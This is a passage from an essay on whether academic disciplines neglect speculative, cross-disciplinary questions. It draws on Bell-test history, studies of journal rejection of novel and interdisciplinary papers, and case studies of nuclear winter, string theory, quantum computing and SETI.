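Suppose one researcher puts the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent. If humanity survives to 2101, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should still give the higher one a probability of about 48 per cent, so a century of waiting would have settled almost nothing. Researchers can test parts of the question, such as how much soot burning cities would put into the atmosphere, and the norm that claims should be testable pushes them towards those parts. That is often an improvement, but somebody still has to put the parts together, and that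 person gets little credit under the norm.

### The foundations of quantum mechanics

The best-known case of a discipline treating a subject as untestable is in physics. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen pointed out that, in quantum mechanics, measuring one of a pair of particles can immediately tell you what a measurement of the other will show, however far apart they are. They concluded that the theory was incomplete. Perhaps the particles had hidden properties from the start that determined what each measurement would show. For almost 30 years most physicists considered this a question for philosophers, because both views seemed to predict the same results.

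In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN who worked on such questions as a sideline, proved that they don't. A later version of his argument needs only a line of algebra. Two laboratories each receive one particle from every pair and choose one of two measurements, and each result is either +1 or −1. If the particles carry instructions, the first has preset answers A and A′, and the second has B and B′. Now consider

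A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal, which makes the second bracket zero, or opposite, which makes the first bracket zero. The total is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2 if the choice of measurement in one laboratory doesn't affect the other. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so a question that had looked philosophical could now be put in numerical terms.

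John Clauser, a graduate student at Columbia University, read Bell's paper and wanted to do the experiment, though senior physicists told him it was a waste of time. In 1969 he published a practical version of the test with Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. He then took a job in radio astronomy at Berkeley under Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, who let him spend part of his time on the experiment. In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman reported that the results broke Bell's limit and agreed with quantum mechanics. Clauser looked for a professorship but never got one, which he later blamed on a stigma attached to the subject. He went to work at a government laboratory instead.

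Clauser reported that Samuel Goudsmit, the editor of the leading American physics journal, the Physical Review, told referees to reject papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics unless they were mathematical and made new quantitative predictions. Some of the discussion moved to Epistemological Letters, a typed newsletter that a Swiss foundation mailed to a private list of readers from 1973 to 1984.

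Goudsmit's rule applied the norm of testability strictly, but it didn't keep out the most important work. Physical Review Letters, from the same publisher, printed both the 1969 proposal and the 1972 result. Even the obscurity of Bell's paper has an innocent explanation. He was visiting the United States, the Physical Review charged authors by the page, and he didn't like to ask his hosts to pay, so he sent the paper to a new journal that soon closed.

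The rule requiring new predictions would have done more damage earlier. Bell reached his theorem by thinking about a hidden-instruction theory that David Bohm had published in the Physical Review in 1952. Bohm had designed the theory to agree with quantum mechanics in every experiment then possible, so it would probably have failed the requirement. Popper would have expected roughly this pattern, in which a theory that can't yet be tested leads to a result that can.

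In 2022 Clauser shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who had carried out later and stricter experiments. Bell had died in 1990. Clauser had hoped quantum mechanics would fail the test, and the physicists who told him it would pass were right. But they were wrong to think the test wasn't worth doing. Other physicists later used Bell's result to design codes that an eavesdropper can't secretly break.

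### Stories with happy endings

Clauser's story is famous because he won a Nobel Prize. If 200 scientists damaged their careers by taking up disreputable subjects, historians would have a story like his whether 20 of them turned out to be right or only one. His story therefore can't show how often stigma holds back good work. Working on cold fusion also damaged some scientists' careers, but most people don't cite those cases as evidence that physicists are closed-minded.

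Clauser's story shows that a discipline can make life hard for someone doing careful work on a question with a clear answer. This doesn't depend on his Nobel Prize, since he failed to find a professorship decades before anyone knew how things would turn out. But it's uncertain why he failed. Academic jobs in American physics became very scarce around 1970, and many physicists with respectable subjects didn't get one either.

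The other two winners had successful academic careers while working on much the same questions. When Aspect visited Bell in 1975 to describe his planned experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job, which he did. Bell evidently thought such work could harm a career, but that a secure post removed most of the risk. A fairer test than these stories would compare the later careers of everyone who published on quantum foundations in, say, 1970 with those of similar physicists who stuck to ordinary topics.

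### Subjects that people avoid

Histories of physics don't mention people who considered such a subject and decided against it, but surveys can reach them. For *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* (2023), a survey about what most people call UFOs, Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell received replies from 1,460 tenured or tenure-track academics in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities. About a fifth said that they or someone they knew had seen something in the sky they couldn't identify, and 37 per cent had at least some interest in researching the subject, although hardly any academic research on it exists.

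This is weak evidence that many academics want to study the subject but are held back by stigma. Only about 4 per cent of the people invited took part, and somebody who finds the subject silly is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If none of the others had any interest, the true share would be about 1.5 per cent. Academics with some interest may also have no plan to act on it. They might find the subject intriguing and have no idea how to study it, which would fit Medawar's explanation of neglect as well as it fits the reputation trap.

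Better evidence comes from researchers caught up in a political controversy. In 2003 American politicians and a conservative campaign group attacked a list of NIH-funded projects, many of them on sexual behaviour and drug use, which the NIH defended. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists involved, and about half reported that they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). A quarter had dropped whole topics, and four had moved to more secure jobs.

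These scientists were describing what they had done, and they had changed course even though their funder took their side. But the hostility came from politicians, and their own colleagues had approved the projects. Someone who expects colleagues to laugh at a question can't count on that support. Still, most of Kempner's respondents kept their topics, so a well-established subject can evidently continue despite a good deal of fear among its researchers, though one that only a handful of people were considering might not.

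## Whether journals turn away work that crosses their boundaries

Researchers who take up an unusual question still have to publish their work, and hiring committees look at where they publish. If journals turn away papers that cross their boundaries, they could keep a question out of the literature even when grant panels and departments are fair. Two research teams have recently obtained publishers' records of rejected papers, which most earlier researchers lacked.

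### How a journal sets its boundary

A journal's scope statement describes the subjects and kinds of paper its editors want. When a paper arrives, an editor either sends it to referees or rejects it at once, which researchers call a desk rejection. *Does peer review identify the best papers?* reports that in 2014 International Studies Quarterly desk-rejected 46.2 per cent of its submissions and the American Journal of Political Science 20.7 per cent, though both eventually accepted about 9 per cent.

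Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, describes the usual desk rejection as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. The editor judges the paper's fit with the journal, its novelty and its interest to readers, none of which has an objective definition. When several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly. Authors usually get no substantive explanation and can't appeal. Nikolić, a physician and bioethicist who has refereed more than 300 papers, accepts that journals need some screening because referees have little time.

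Work between fields is especially vulnerable to rejection at this stage, because the editor is judging whether it belongs in the journal. An economics editor can return a paper on human extinction as unsuitable without judging its argument. Journals can also be more lenient toward neglected subjects within their scope. In *Implementation science* (2015), the editors of Implementation Science, a journal about putting medical research into practice, explained that they desk-reject many studies that seem to add little but welcome more modest contributions on important, neglected topics in health care.

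If a paper passes the editor's first screening, the editor has to find referees who understand it. Vesma (2026), in *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research*, surveyed 164 researchers at a British university who considered themselves interdisciplinary, and interviewed 12. Authors complained of unsuitable referees, referees complained of papers outside their expertise, and editors said that a general shortage of referees made cross-field papers even harder to place. Yet authors gave their experience a median rating of 3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Of the 82 who had contributed to an interdisciplinary paper that went through peer review, only two had never had one accepted. The other half of the sample had contributed to no such paper, and the survey can't show how many of them had given up on one.

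The best-regarded journals in a discipline have a further reason to stay near its centre, since they can choose among many good papers and their editors probably favour those that most members of the discipline will want to read and cite. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, compared three British centres for the study of innovation with three leading business schools. The top journals in the Association of Business Schools' ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones. The business schools therefore scored higher than the innovation centres on that ranking, but citation-based measures didn't support the difference.

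Such rankings can affect a whole department. Rafols and colleagues cite evidence that the rank of the journals a department published in was by far the strongest predictor of its result in Britain's 2008 research assessment, although the assessors didn't formally use rankings. But a ranking that business schools draw up will naturally favour business research, and some of the most prestigious natural science journals, such as Nature, cover many fields.

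Editors also seem somewhat able to pick out better papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* examined ecology papers that one journal had rejected and another later published. On average, these papers received about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that accepted them. This is reasonable evidence that the rejecting editors had noticed weaknesses, though citations are a poorer guide to papers that fall between fields, as the Florida records suggested.

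### Broad topics and broad references

In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) analysed records of 128,950 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2022 to 62 journals from IOP Publishing, the publishing company of Britain's Institute of Physics. The records include many manuscripts that the journals rejected. Most of the journals cover the physical sciences, though a few cover subjects such as environmental health and physics teaching.

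They measured a paper's breadth in two ways. The topic score depends on the title and abstract, and the reference score on the works the paper cites. OpenAlex, the catalogue that Jehn and colleagues searched for work on catastrophic risks, has software that tags each work with one or more of 19 broad fields. Xiang and colleagues put the tags into the formula

I = 1 − Σ s_ij p_i p_j,

where p_i is the share of tags that belong to field i, and s_ij is the similarity of fields i and j, which is 1 for a field compared with itself. The sum is the average similarity of two tags drawn at random, so I behaves much like the Australian measure of interdisciplinary distance.

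Suppose a paper estimates how much a severe solar storm would raise food prices, and the software tags its title and abstract as half physics and half economics. If the similarity of those two fields is 0.1, the topic score is 0.45, above the average of 0.32. If nine-tenths of the references are to physics and the rest to economics, the reference score is 0.16, far below the average of 0.47. If the references were instead split equally among physics, economics and biology (for the crops), and each pair of fields had a similarity of 0.1, the reference score would be 0.60 and the topic score would stay the same.

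Submissions with a topic score one standard deviation higher were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while those with a reference score one standard deviation higher were 0.9 points more likely. The two scores tend to rise together, so looking at either one alone understates its effect. When the equation includes both, the topic penalty and the reference bonus each grow to about 2 points.

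Xiang and colleagues' fullest equation also lets the effect of one score depend on the other. The table shows the equation's rough estimates of how a paper's chance of acceptance differs, in percentage points, from that of a paper with average scores on both. "Narrow" means one standard deviation below average and "broad" means one above.

| | Narrow references | Broad references |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topic | +1 | +3 |
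| Broad topic | −5 | +1 |

Papers with broad topics and broad references do about as well as papers that are narrow on both. Papers with broad topics but narrow references do worse, like the first version of the solar storm paper. Some of that penalty may be deserved, since an author who writes about food prices and cites almost no economics has probably missed something. It may also arise because referees expect to see their own field in the reference list.

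Papers on broad topics were more likely to be accepted than narrower ones in the 28 of the 62 journals that IOP lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, but less likely in the single-subject journals. Xiang and colleagues advise authors who write for single-subject journals to keep the topic within one discipline and cite widely. The advice to cite widely has mixed support, because in those journals papers with broad references received more positive referees' reports but were not accepted more often.

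These effects are small. If the topic penalty rises steadily with breadth, a paper on the broadest possible topic would be 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than one on the narrowest. The journals accepted 54 per cent of the papers in the sample, so this is a relative loss of about a tenth, compared with 28 per cent for the most interdisciplinary grant proposals in Australia. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the penalty shouldn't deter anyone from crossing fields.

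Rejected papers made up 60.5 per cent of all submissions but only 45.1 per cent of the sample, because a rejected paper appears in OpenAlex only if its author publishes it elsewhere or posts it online. The true penalty could be larger than estimated if rejected papers with broad topics are more likely than others to never appear there. Xiang and colleagues also had no direct measure of a paper's quality and relied on its authors' earlier publications and citations.

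Evidence from other fields is similarly mixed. Xiang and colleagues cite a study of finance preprints, which found that preprints that fitted poorly into established fields were less likely to reach a top journal, but those that cited other fields were more likely to. Vesma writes that Lee Sigelman, an editor of the American Political Science Review, found that papers whose authors came from several disciplines had a slightly better chance of acceptance there.

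### Novel papers at Cell and in physics

Misha Teplitskiy, one of Xiang's co-authors, had earlier used similar records to test whether journals avoid new ideas. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues studied 20,538 papers submitted to the biology journals Cell and Cell Reports between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 of IOP's journals in 2018. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often other papers cite the two together with how often this would happen by chance. A paper's novelty score depends on its most unusual pairs, and its conventionality score on its typical ones. A biology paper that cites the usual biology journals and a few geology journals could score highly on both.

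Papers in the most novel fifth were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent. Most of this preference came from editors. At Cell, they sent the most novel papers to referees 14.5 points more often than the least novel. After review, they accepted the most novel papers 18.1 points more often, even when referees had been equally enthusiastic about both. Referees showed no strong preference for or against novel papers, and disagreed about them no more than about others.

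Conventionality helped even more. The most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth, although Cell's editors tended to favor less conventional papers. Together, these estimates imply that a paper with unusual references throughout would have a chance of acceptance about 14 points lower than one with ordinary references throughout. So the journals mostly favored papers that added a few unusual connections to a familiar body of work. Papers that cited many different journals for their length also did worse overall, mainly at Cell Reports.

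These results contrast with the low scores that Boudreau and colleagues found for novel grant proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the difference with a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in which reviewers want ideas that will change what scientists believe. An idea can do that only if scientists doubt it beforehand. Reviewers of a proposal share that doubt, and a proposal, unlike a finished paper, has no results to persuade them. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject a novel idea as a proposal and welcome it as a paper.

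The sample also omits about half of the papers that Cell rejected, because Teplitskiy and colleagues couldn't find published versions of them, and it covers fewer than one in six of the physics journals' 44,350 submissions. They usually had to measure a paper's novelty from its published version, which might have changed after rejection, though the scores before and after were similar in a subset of Cell papers.

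### Why novel papers can still end up in lesser journals

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017), a well-known earlier study, seems to point the other way. It examined 661,643 research articles published in 2001. It counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. By this standard, 89 per cent of papers had no novelty. The study classed the top 1 per cent in each field as highly novel.

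Their example is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing blade inside an electron microscope so that it could photograph a block of tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, and nine of the 171 possible pairs were new. Each new pair linked a materials science journal with one in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. Neuroscientists later used the method to map connections in the brain. The paper appeared in a prominent journal, PLOS Biology, but it took until 2012 to join the most-cited 1 per cent of biology papers published in 2004.

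Highly novel papers tended to follow this slow course. Over 15 years, their odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent were 57 per cent higher than those of comparable papers with no novelty, but in the first two years they were less likely to be in that group. Their late success came from citations in other disciplines. In their own field, they were no more likely to be top-cited, even after 15 years. Highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited.

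Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals than similar papers. Prominence is usually measured by impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year. After adjusting for field, number of authors and length of reference list, it was about 17 per cent lower for highly novel papers and 10 per cent lower for moderately novel ones. Without these adjustments, the averages were higher for novel papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors who want a high impact factor may avoid papers that will take years to attract citations.

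Teplitskiy's and Wang's teams disagree partly because they used different measures. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the most unusual fifth of papers with the least unusual fifth, while Wang and colleagues focused mainly on the extreme 1 per cent. An editor might like moderately unusual papers and distrust extreme ones. In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) checked both kinds of score against the labels that experts gave to biomedical papers. The kind Teplitskiy's team used mostly matched the experts' judgements, such as whether a paper presented a new finding, while the kind Wang's team used mostly didn't. This favours Teplitskiy's more optimistic result, though the experts labelled only papers they were recommending.

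Both results could also be true, because Teplitskiy's team studied which submissions a journal accepts, while Wang's team studied where papers end up. For example, a leading journal might receive 20 of every 100 novel papers and accept eight of them, or 40 per cent, but receive 50 of every 100 conventional papers and accept 15, or 30 per cent. The journal would favour novel papers and still publish almost twice as many conventional ones. This pattern would arise if researchers expected the journal to reject novel papers and so submitted fewer of them, just as grant applicants hold back projects. However, nobody has shown that researchers send novel papers to less prestigious journals, and the two studies also cover different journals and years.

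Novel papers may also take longer to get through review. Liang, Mao and Li (2022), in *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, scored more than 700,000 biomedical articles from 2001 to 2014 on how far they disrupt existing knowledge. As the score rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the expected time from submission to acceptance rose from 100 to 137 days. The delay needn't be a sign of hostility. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) finds that published papers that went through more demanding review tend to have more influence later, perhaps because referees look harder at ambitious claims. Both studies cover only accepted papers.

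### A paper with no natural journal

Someone who writes about a neglected question may have no obvious journal to send the paper to and few respected papers to cite. This research largely leaves out such papers. Wang and colleagues began with 785,324 articles and dropped about 123,000 of them, or 16 per cent, because they cited fewer than two journals in the database. A paper that cites books, government reports and only one journal has no pairs of journals, so it can't have a novelty score. Their main measure also ignored any new pair that nobody cited again within three years, so a paper that connected two fields didn't count as novel if nobody followed it.

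The samples also consist mainly of papers that authors thought suitable for a physics or biology journal. Wang and colleagues included other subjects, but several of their findings didn't hold up in the social sciences and humanities, where they suspect the database's coverage is too limited. The findings may therefore not apply to a philosopher's paper on how much the lives of future people matter.

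The studies' findings aren't encouraging for such a paper. It would probably combine a broad topic with a short or lopsided reference list, the combination that did worst in the IOP records. It would also lack the familiar body of references that helped most in Teplitskiy's data. Gross and Bergstrom's model gives another reason for concern. Referees may treat a speculative paper much as they would a novel grant proposal because, although the work is finished, it often has no results that would change a sceptical referee's mind.

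A penalty of the size in the IOP records would still keep little of this work out of print, because authors can submit to other journals. With a 30 per cent chance at each journal, a paper sent to five journals has an 83 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Reducing the chance at each journal to 25 per cent lowers this to 76 per cent. But if every editor thinks the paper belongs somewhere else, and the chance at each journal is only 2 per cent, five attempts give a 10 per cent chance. No one has published a measurement of how often this happens.

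Researchers can also change a paper to suit a journal. The solar storm researcher could drop the food prices and send a study of damaged satellites to a physics journal, where it would have a good chance. Physicists would gain a useful paper, but the original question would remain unanswered. Other researchers will put their work in a book or on a website, as many people who write about AI safety have done, and some will never write it up.

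IOP's interdisciplinary journals show no topic penalty, which is the best evidence that journals could do better, though researchers who choose those journals may write a different kind of paper. A new journal for work on catastrophic risks would give authors an editor who considers the subject within scope. The editor would still have to find referees for each paper, and young researchers would have little reason to publish there if hiring committees preferred the leading journals in their disciplines.

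## Speculative questions that disciplines did take up

Some speculative, cross-field and long-horizon questions have become busy areas of research, which would be surprising if academic institutions shut such questions out. Hundreds of physicists took up string theory with no prospect of an experimental test, and the US government spent heavily on quantum computers long before anyone could build a useful one. Other questions drew less sustained interest. Research on nuclear winter surged in the 1980s but soon declined, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence has stayed small for more than 60 years. Four things might explain why some of these areas grew more than others: a method that an existing field respects, a home in university departments, an early funder, and a new result that gives people a reason to join.

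### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool much of the Earth for months. It is speculative because nobody can test it directly, and it crosses fields because an estimate requires knowledge of weapons, fires, smoke and climate. Although it concerns the future, a team with a computer model can publish an estimate within the term of an ordinary grant.

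The research began with a set of studies on nuclear war that Ambio, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned in 1980. The journal's editors asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. According to Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), Crutzen and his co-author John Birks calculated the damage to the ozone layer, a subject Crutzen knew well, and found little, because smaller warheads were replacing the largest bombs. Then they happened to think of smoke. Their quick calculations, published in 1982, suggested that it could absorb a large fraction of the sunlight.

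In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues, three of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, estimated that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war would bring land temperatures down to about −20 °C within a month. Sagan (1983) recalls that the group had already calculated how much volcanic dust cools the Earth, with results that agreed well with measurements, before joining forces with Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons. Nobody could check the estimate for nuclear war, but it used the method the group had tested on volcanoes.

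Other climate scientists criticised the work heavily. The model treated the planet as all land or all ocean and ignored the seasons. Better models could address these objections, and researchers built them. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, count eleven comprehensive studies over the next eight years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Many found milder effects than Sagan's group had, though most still found serious ones.

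Funding also came quickly. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts federal spending on the subject at $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986, mostly from the Departments of Defense and Energy. The agencies took the money from their existing budgets and made no commitment beyond 1986. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the director of Ames initially objected to the work because he was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and he dropped his objections only after Sagan intervened. A group without a member as famous as Sagan might have had more trouble.

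After this short boom, publications fell to one or two a year by 1987 and almost stopped by 1994, although nobody had refuted the main conclusion. Scouras and colleagues mostly blame the end of the Cold War, along with impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that were hard to reduce. But most of the decline happened while the Soviet Union still existed, so the end of the Cold War can't explain all of it. Their count of publications leaves out studies of single parts of the problem, such as how cities burn, so it may exaggerate the fall.

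Research revived in 2007, when scientists used faster computers and better climate models to study how a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could affect the climate. Researchers had probably stayed away partly because they had done what they could with their earlier tools, but American and Russian arsenals were still large throughout the gap. The question remains open. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, recommends more research, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

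### String theory

String theory started as an attempt to explain experimental data. In 1968 the physicist Gabriele Veneziano found a formula that described how certain particles scatter off one another, and others realised that it described tiny vibrating strings. Schwarz (2007), in *The Early Years of String Theory*, recalls that several hundred theorists worked on the idea. By the mid-1970s a better theory of the same particles had appeared and nearly all of them had left. They had good reasons to leave, because string theory required 10 or 26 dimensions and a massless particle that didn't match anything in the data.

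John Schwarz and Joël Scherk kept working on string theory, and in 1974 they showed that an unwanted particle in the theory behaved as the carrier of gravity should. Tamiaki Yoneya had independently reached the same result a little earlier. Schwarz and Scherk proposed string theory as a single theory of all the forces. The strings now had to be about 10^19 times smaller than before, far too small for any particle accelerator to detect, which made the theory speculative and any benefit from it very distant. The theory also crossed a boundary within physics, because particle physicists and gravity specialists went to different meetings and read different journals. Schwarz says the calculation was easy and the hard part was thinking of the question.

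Over the next decade, people other than Scherk and Schwarz cited the 1974 paper only about 20 times. Schwarz recalls that physicists listened politely and, as far as he knows, nobody called the two of them crackpots, so his account doesn't describe a reputation trap. Other physicists had other things to do, and some key people may not have heard of the proposal. Pierre Ramond, who had helped to develop the theory, writes in *Memoirs of an Early String Theorist* (2007) that he left mainly because the community wasn't interested and jobs were scarce. Schwarz was luckier, because the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann had become intrigued by his work. This led to a research post at the California Institute of Technology in 1972, and Gell-Mann later gave him money to invite collaborators, including Michael Green.

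In August 1984 Green and Schwarz solved a problem that had seemed likely to rule out string theory. Nature distinguishes left from right in some particle interactions, so a realistic theory has to do so too. But theories that do this often suffer from "anomalies", in which quantum effects violate conservation laws that the theory needs to make sense. After working on the problem on and off for almost two years, Green and Schwarz found that the two contributions to the anomaly cancelled exactly if the theory had one particular mathematical symmetry. Before the end of the year, other physicists had found versions of string theory that looked a good deal like known particle physics.

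By early 1985 string theory was mainstream. Schwarz describes a sudden change "from benign neglect to unbounded euphoria" and thinks neither was warranted. Joseph Polchinski, who had known very little about strings, recalls in *Memories of a Theoretical Physicist* (2017) that he had spent several years trying to unify the forces and that string theory apparently did it. Prestige also helped. *David Olive* (2020), a biography of another early string theorist, attributes the spread of the new ideas to the "unique influence" of Edward Witten. The two causes are hard to separate, partly because the people who built the unified theory seldom gave reasons beyond a general appeal to unification, as *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024) points out.

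No new experimental evidence had appeared. In 2007 Schwarz still considered the existence of gravity the only direct experimental evidence for strings, and gravity was known before string theory.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer can. Richard Feynman discussed the idea at a conference in 1981, and David Deutsch developed it in 1985. Both were thinking about the foundations of quantum mechanics, the subject John Clauser blamed for his failure to find a professorship. Quantum computing had all three features of a question that disciplines might neglect: nobody knew whether such a machine could work, the theory belonged to both physics and computer science, and building one would take decades.

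For years theorists could show only that quantum computers would be good at contrived problems. Peter Shor, a mathematician at the corporate laboratory Bell Labs, wanted to find a useful one. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), he recalls serving on the committee that chose papers for a leading computer science conference in 1994. Dan Simon had submitted a proof that a quantum computer could vastly outperform an ordinary one at finding a hidden repeating pattern. Shor argued for the paper, but the committee rejected it.

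Simon's proof gave Shor the clue he needed, because finding a repeating pattern is also a way to factor numbers. For example, dividing the powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, finding the length of the pattern was far beyond any ordinary computer, and some widely used codes depended on that.

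Shor told nobody that he was working on a related code-breaking problem, because he thought it was a long shot. He solved it in April 1994 and worked out how to factor numbers a few days later. The news spread among computer scientists within the week. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, held a workshop on quantum computing that August. Its physicists in Boulder had been trapping charged atoms to make better clocks, and realised that much the same equipment could do quantum calculations. In December 1995 they announced the first working component of a quantum computer.

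Physicists also had a serious objection, which Rolf Landauer raised within weeks of Shor's discovery. A calculation with a billion steps would need each step to be accurate to about one part in a billion, which experimenters thought impossible. Ordinary computers can correct mistakes by keeping spare copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Shor got around this by spreading one unit of quantum information over nine particles, so that an error in any one of them could be repaired. John Preskill notes in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that within two and a half years of the factoring result, theorists had shown how to compute reliably with imperfect parts.

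Most of the money for quantum computing came after the result. The Army Research Office's chief scientist, quoted by Pappalardo in *Researchers cast wary eye on atomic-level computing*, said that US government funding rose from near zero in 1994 to $80 million a year about a decade later. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects American ones, was a major funder. According to MeriTalk, its research director has said that it paid for hundreds if not thousands of PhD students in quantum science and related fields. *L'ordinateur quantique*, which counts papers in a physics and engineering database, finds that publications also rose sharply from 1994.

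This is close to what the judgement view predicts, since researchers entered the field when a discovery gave them something to work on, and funders followed. This case is also the clearest example of an idea that very few people worked on for more than a decade.

### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is speculative because nobody knows whether there is anything to find. It draws on astronomy, biology and engineering, and it could take centuries. It began respectably around 1960, when scientists proposed looking for radio signals, laser beams, waste heat from alien industry, and alien objects in our solar system. Charles Townes, who later let Clauser do his experiment at Berkeley, co-wrote the laser proposal. Frank Drake used a government radio telescope in West Virginia to listen to two nearby stars.

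NASA became interested in searching for technosignatures in the 1970s. *Searches for Technosignatures* (Wright 2019) describes how politicians twice stopped the work. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave the programme one of the "Golden Fleece" awards he used to ridicule wasteful spending, and it lost its funding. After years of lobbying by Sagan and others, NASA began a large radio survey in October 1992. Less than a year later, Senator Richard Bryan persuaded Congress to cancel it and announced that he hoped this would be "the end of Martian hunting at the taxpayer's expense". He also made it known that NASA's whole budget would be at risk if it tried again.

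Between then and 2019, NASA and the National Science Foundation together gave $4.7 million to searches for alien technology. The government spent more than that on nuclear winter research in 1986 alone, even without adjusting for inflation. Funding has not improved much since 2019. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches with the Green Bank Telescope* (2026) puts NASA's spending on the subject at 0.0007 per cent of its budget between 1994 and 2024, and criticises a 2022 rule change for making it harder to apply for funding.

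Private donors stepped in, and three of them gave more than $10 million each. But by Wright's count, only five people in the United States had ever earned a PhD in the physical sciences mainly for work on SETI, and four of them had the same supervisor at Harvard. Wright thinks the two facts are connected, because donors mostly paid for searches outside universities, whereas ordinary science grants also train students. At NASA, the subject was "somewhat homeless", since some searches look at other galaxies and so didn't fit the programme for studying planets around other stars. Wright was writing to persuade astronomers to recommend more funding, so his account is one-sided.

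Astronomers were ambivalent about SETI. A 2010 survey of the profession's priorities described detecting a signal as "certainly a long shot" but possibly the only definitive evidence of life elsewhere. NASA later pointed out that the survey had not recommended funding. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) mentions colleagues who saw SETI as a drain on "real science". The name SETI had become a problem, so researchers started calling the subject "technosignatures", a word that a NASA official said in 2018 provoked fewer "antibodies" at the agency.

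### Comparing the cases

String theory and quantum computing each appear twice in the table, because they changed so much after one result.

| Question and period | Respected method | University home | Main early support | New result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, from 1982 | Climate models | Partial, in atmospheric science | US defence and energy departments | Smoke calculations | Boom, then a long lull |
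| String theory, 1974–84 | Particle theory | Physics | A patron at one university | Link to gravity | A handful of people |
| String theory, from 1984 | Particle theory | Physics | Ordinary physics posts | Anomalies cancel | Lasting growth |
| Quantum computing, 1981–94 | Quantum theory and computer science | Little | Almost none | Contrived problems only | A handful of people |
| Quantum computing, from 1994 | The same, plus atomic physics | Physics and computer science | US military and intelligence agencies | Fast factoring | Lasting growth |
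| SETI, from about 1960 | Radio astronomy | Very little | NASA until 1993, then donors | None | Small throughout |

Every row includes a respected method, so having one can't explain why some questions did better than others. It may still be necessary, since nobody in these cases had to invent a whole method before starting.

The evidence is strongest for the importance of a new result, because string theory had the same methods and the same departments before and after 1984. But the result has to bear on a problem researchers already care about. The 1974 result was arguably more important than the 1984 one, but particle physicists ignored it because they weren't working on gravity. By 1984 many of them wanted to unify the forces. Shor's result similarly mattered to people who cared about codes but had never cared about quantum computers.

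A subject seems more likely to last if it gives students a dissertation topic and a department that might hire them. String theory and quantum computing offered both. Nuclear winter didn't, at least not as a speciality, and its researchers could easily return to other problems in climate science. Funding for SETI searches produced few new specialists. Early funding seems to matter less, since string theory revived without a special programme and nuclear winter faded despite having had one. But quantum computing would probably have grown more slowly without the code-breakers' money.

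Four cases can't show how strong any of these effects is. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and several explanations would fit the few combinations here. The cases are also famous, which makes them as unrepresentative as Clauser's story, and much of the evidence comes from participants' memories.

### What each explanation has to concede

Defenders of the institutional view have to concede that universities can eventually take up a question that is speculative, cross-disciplinary and slow to pay off. Quantum computing was all three, and physicists and computer scientists took it up within months of Shor's discovery. One leading conference rejected Simon's paper, but another published it the same year.

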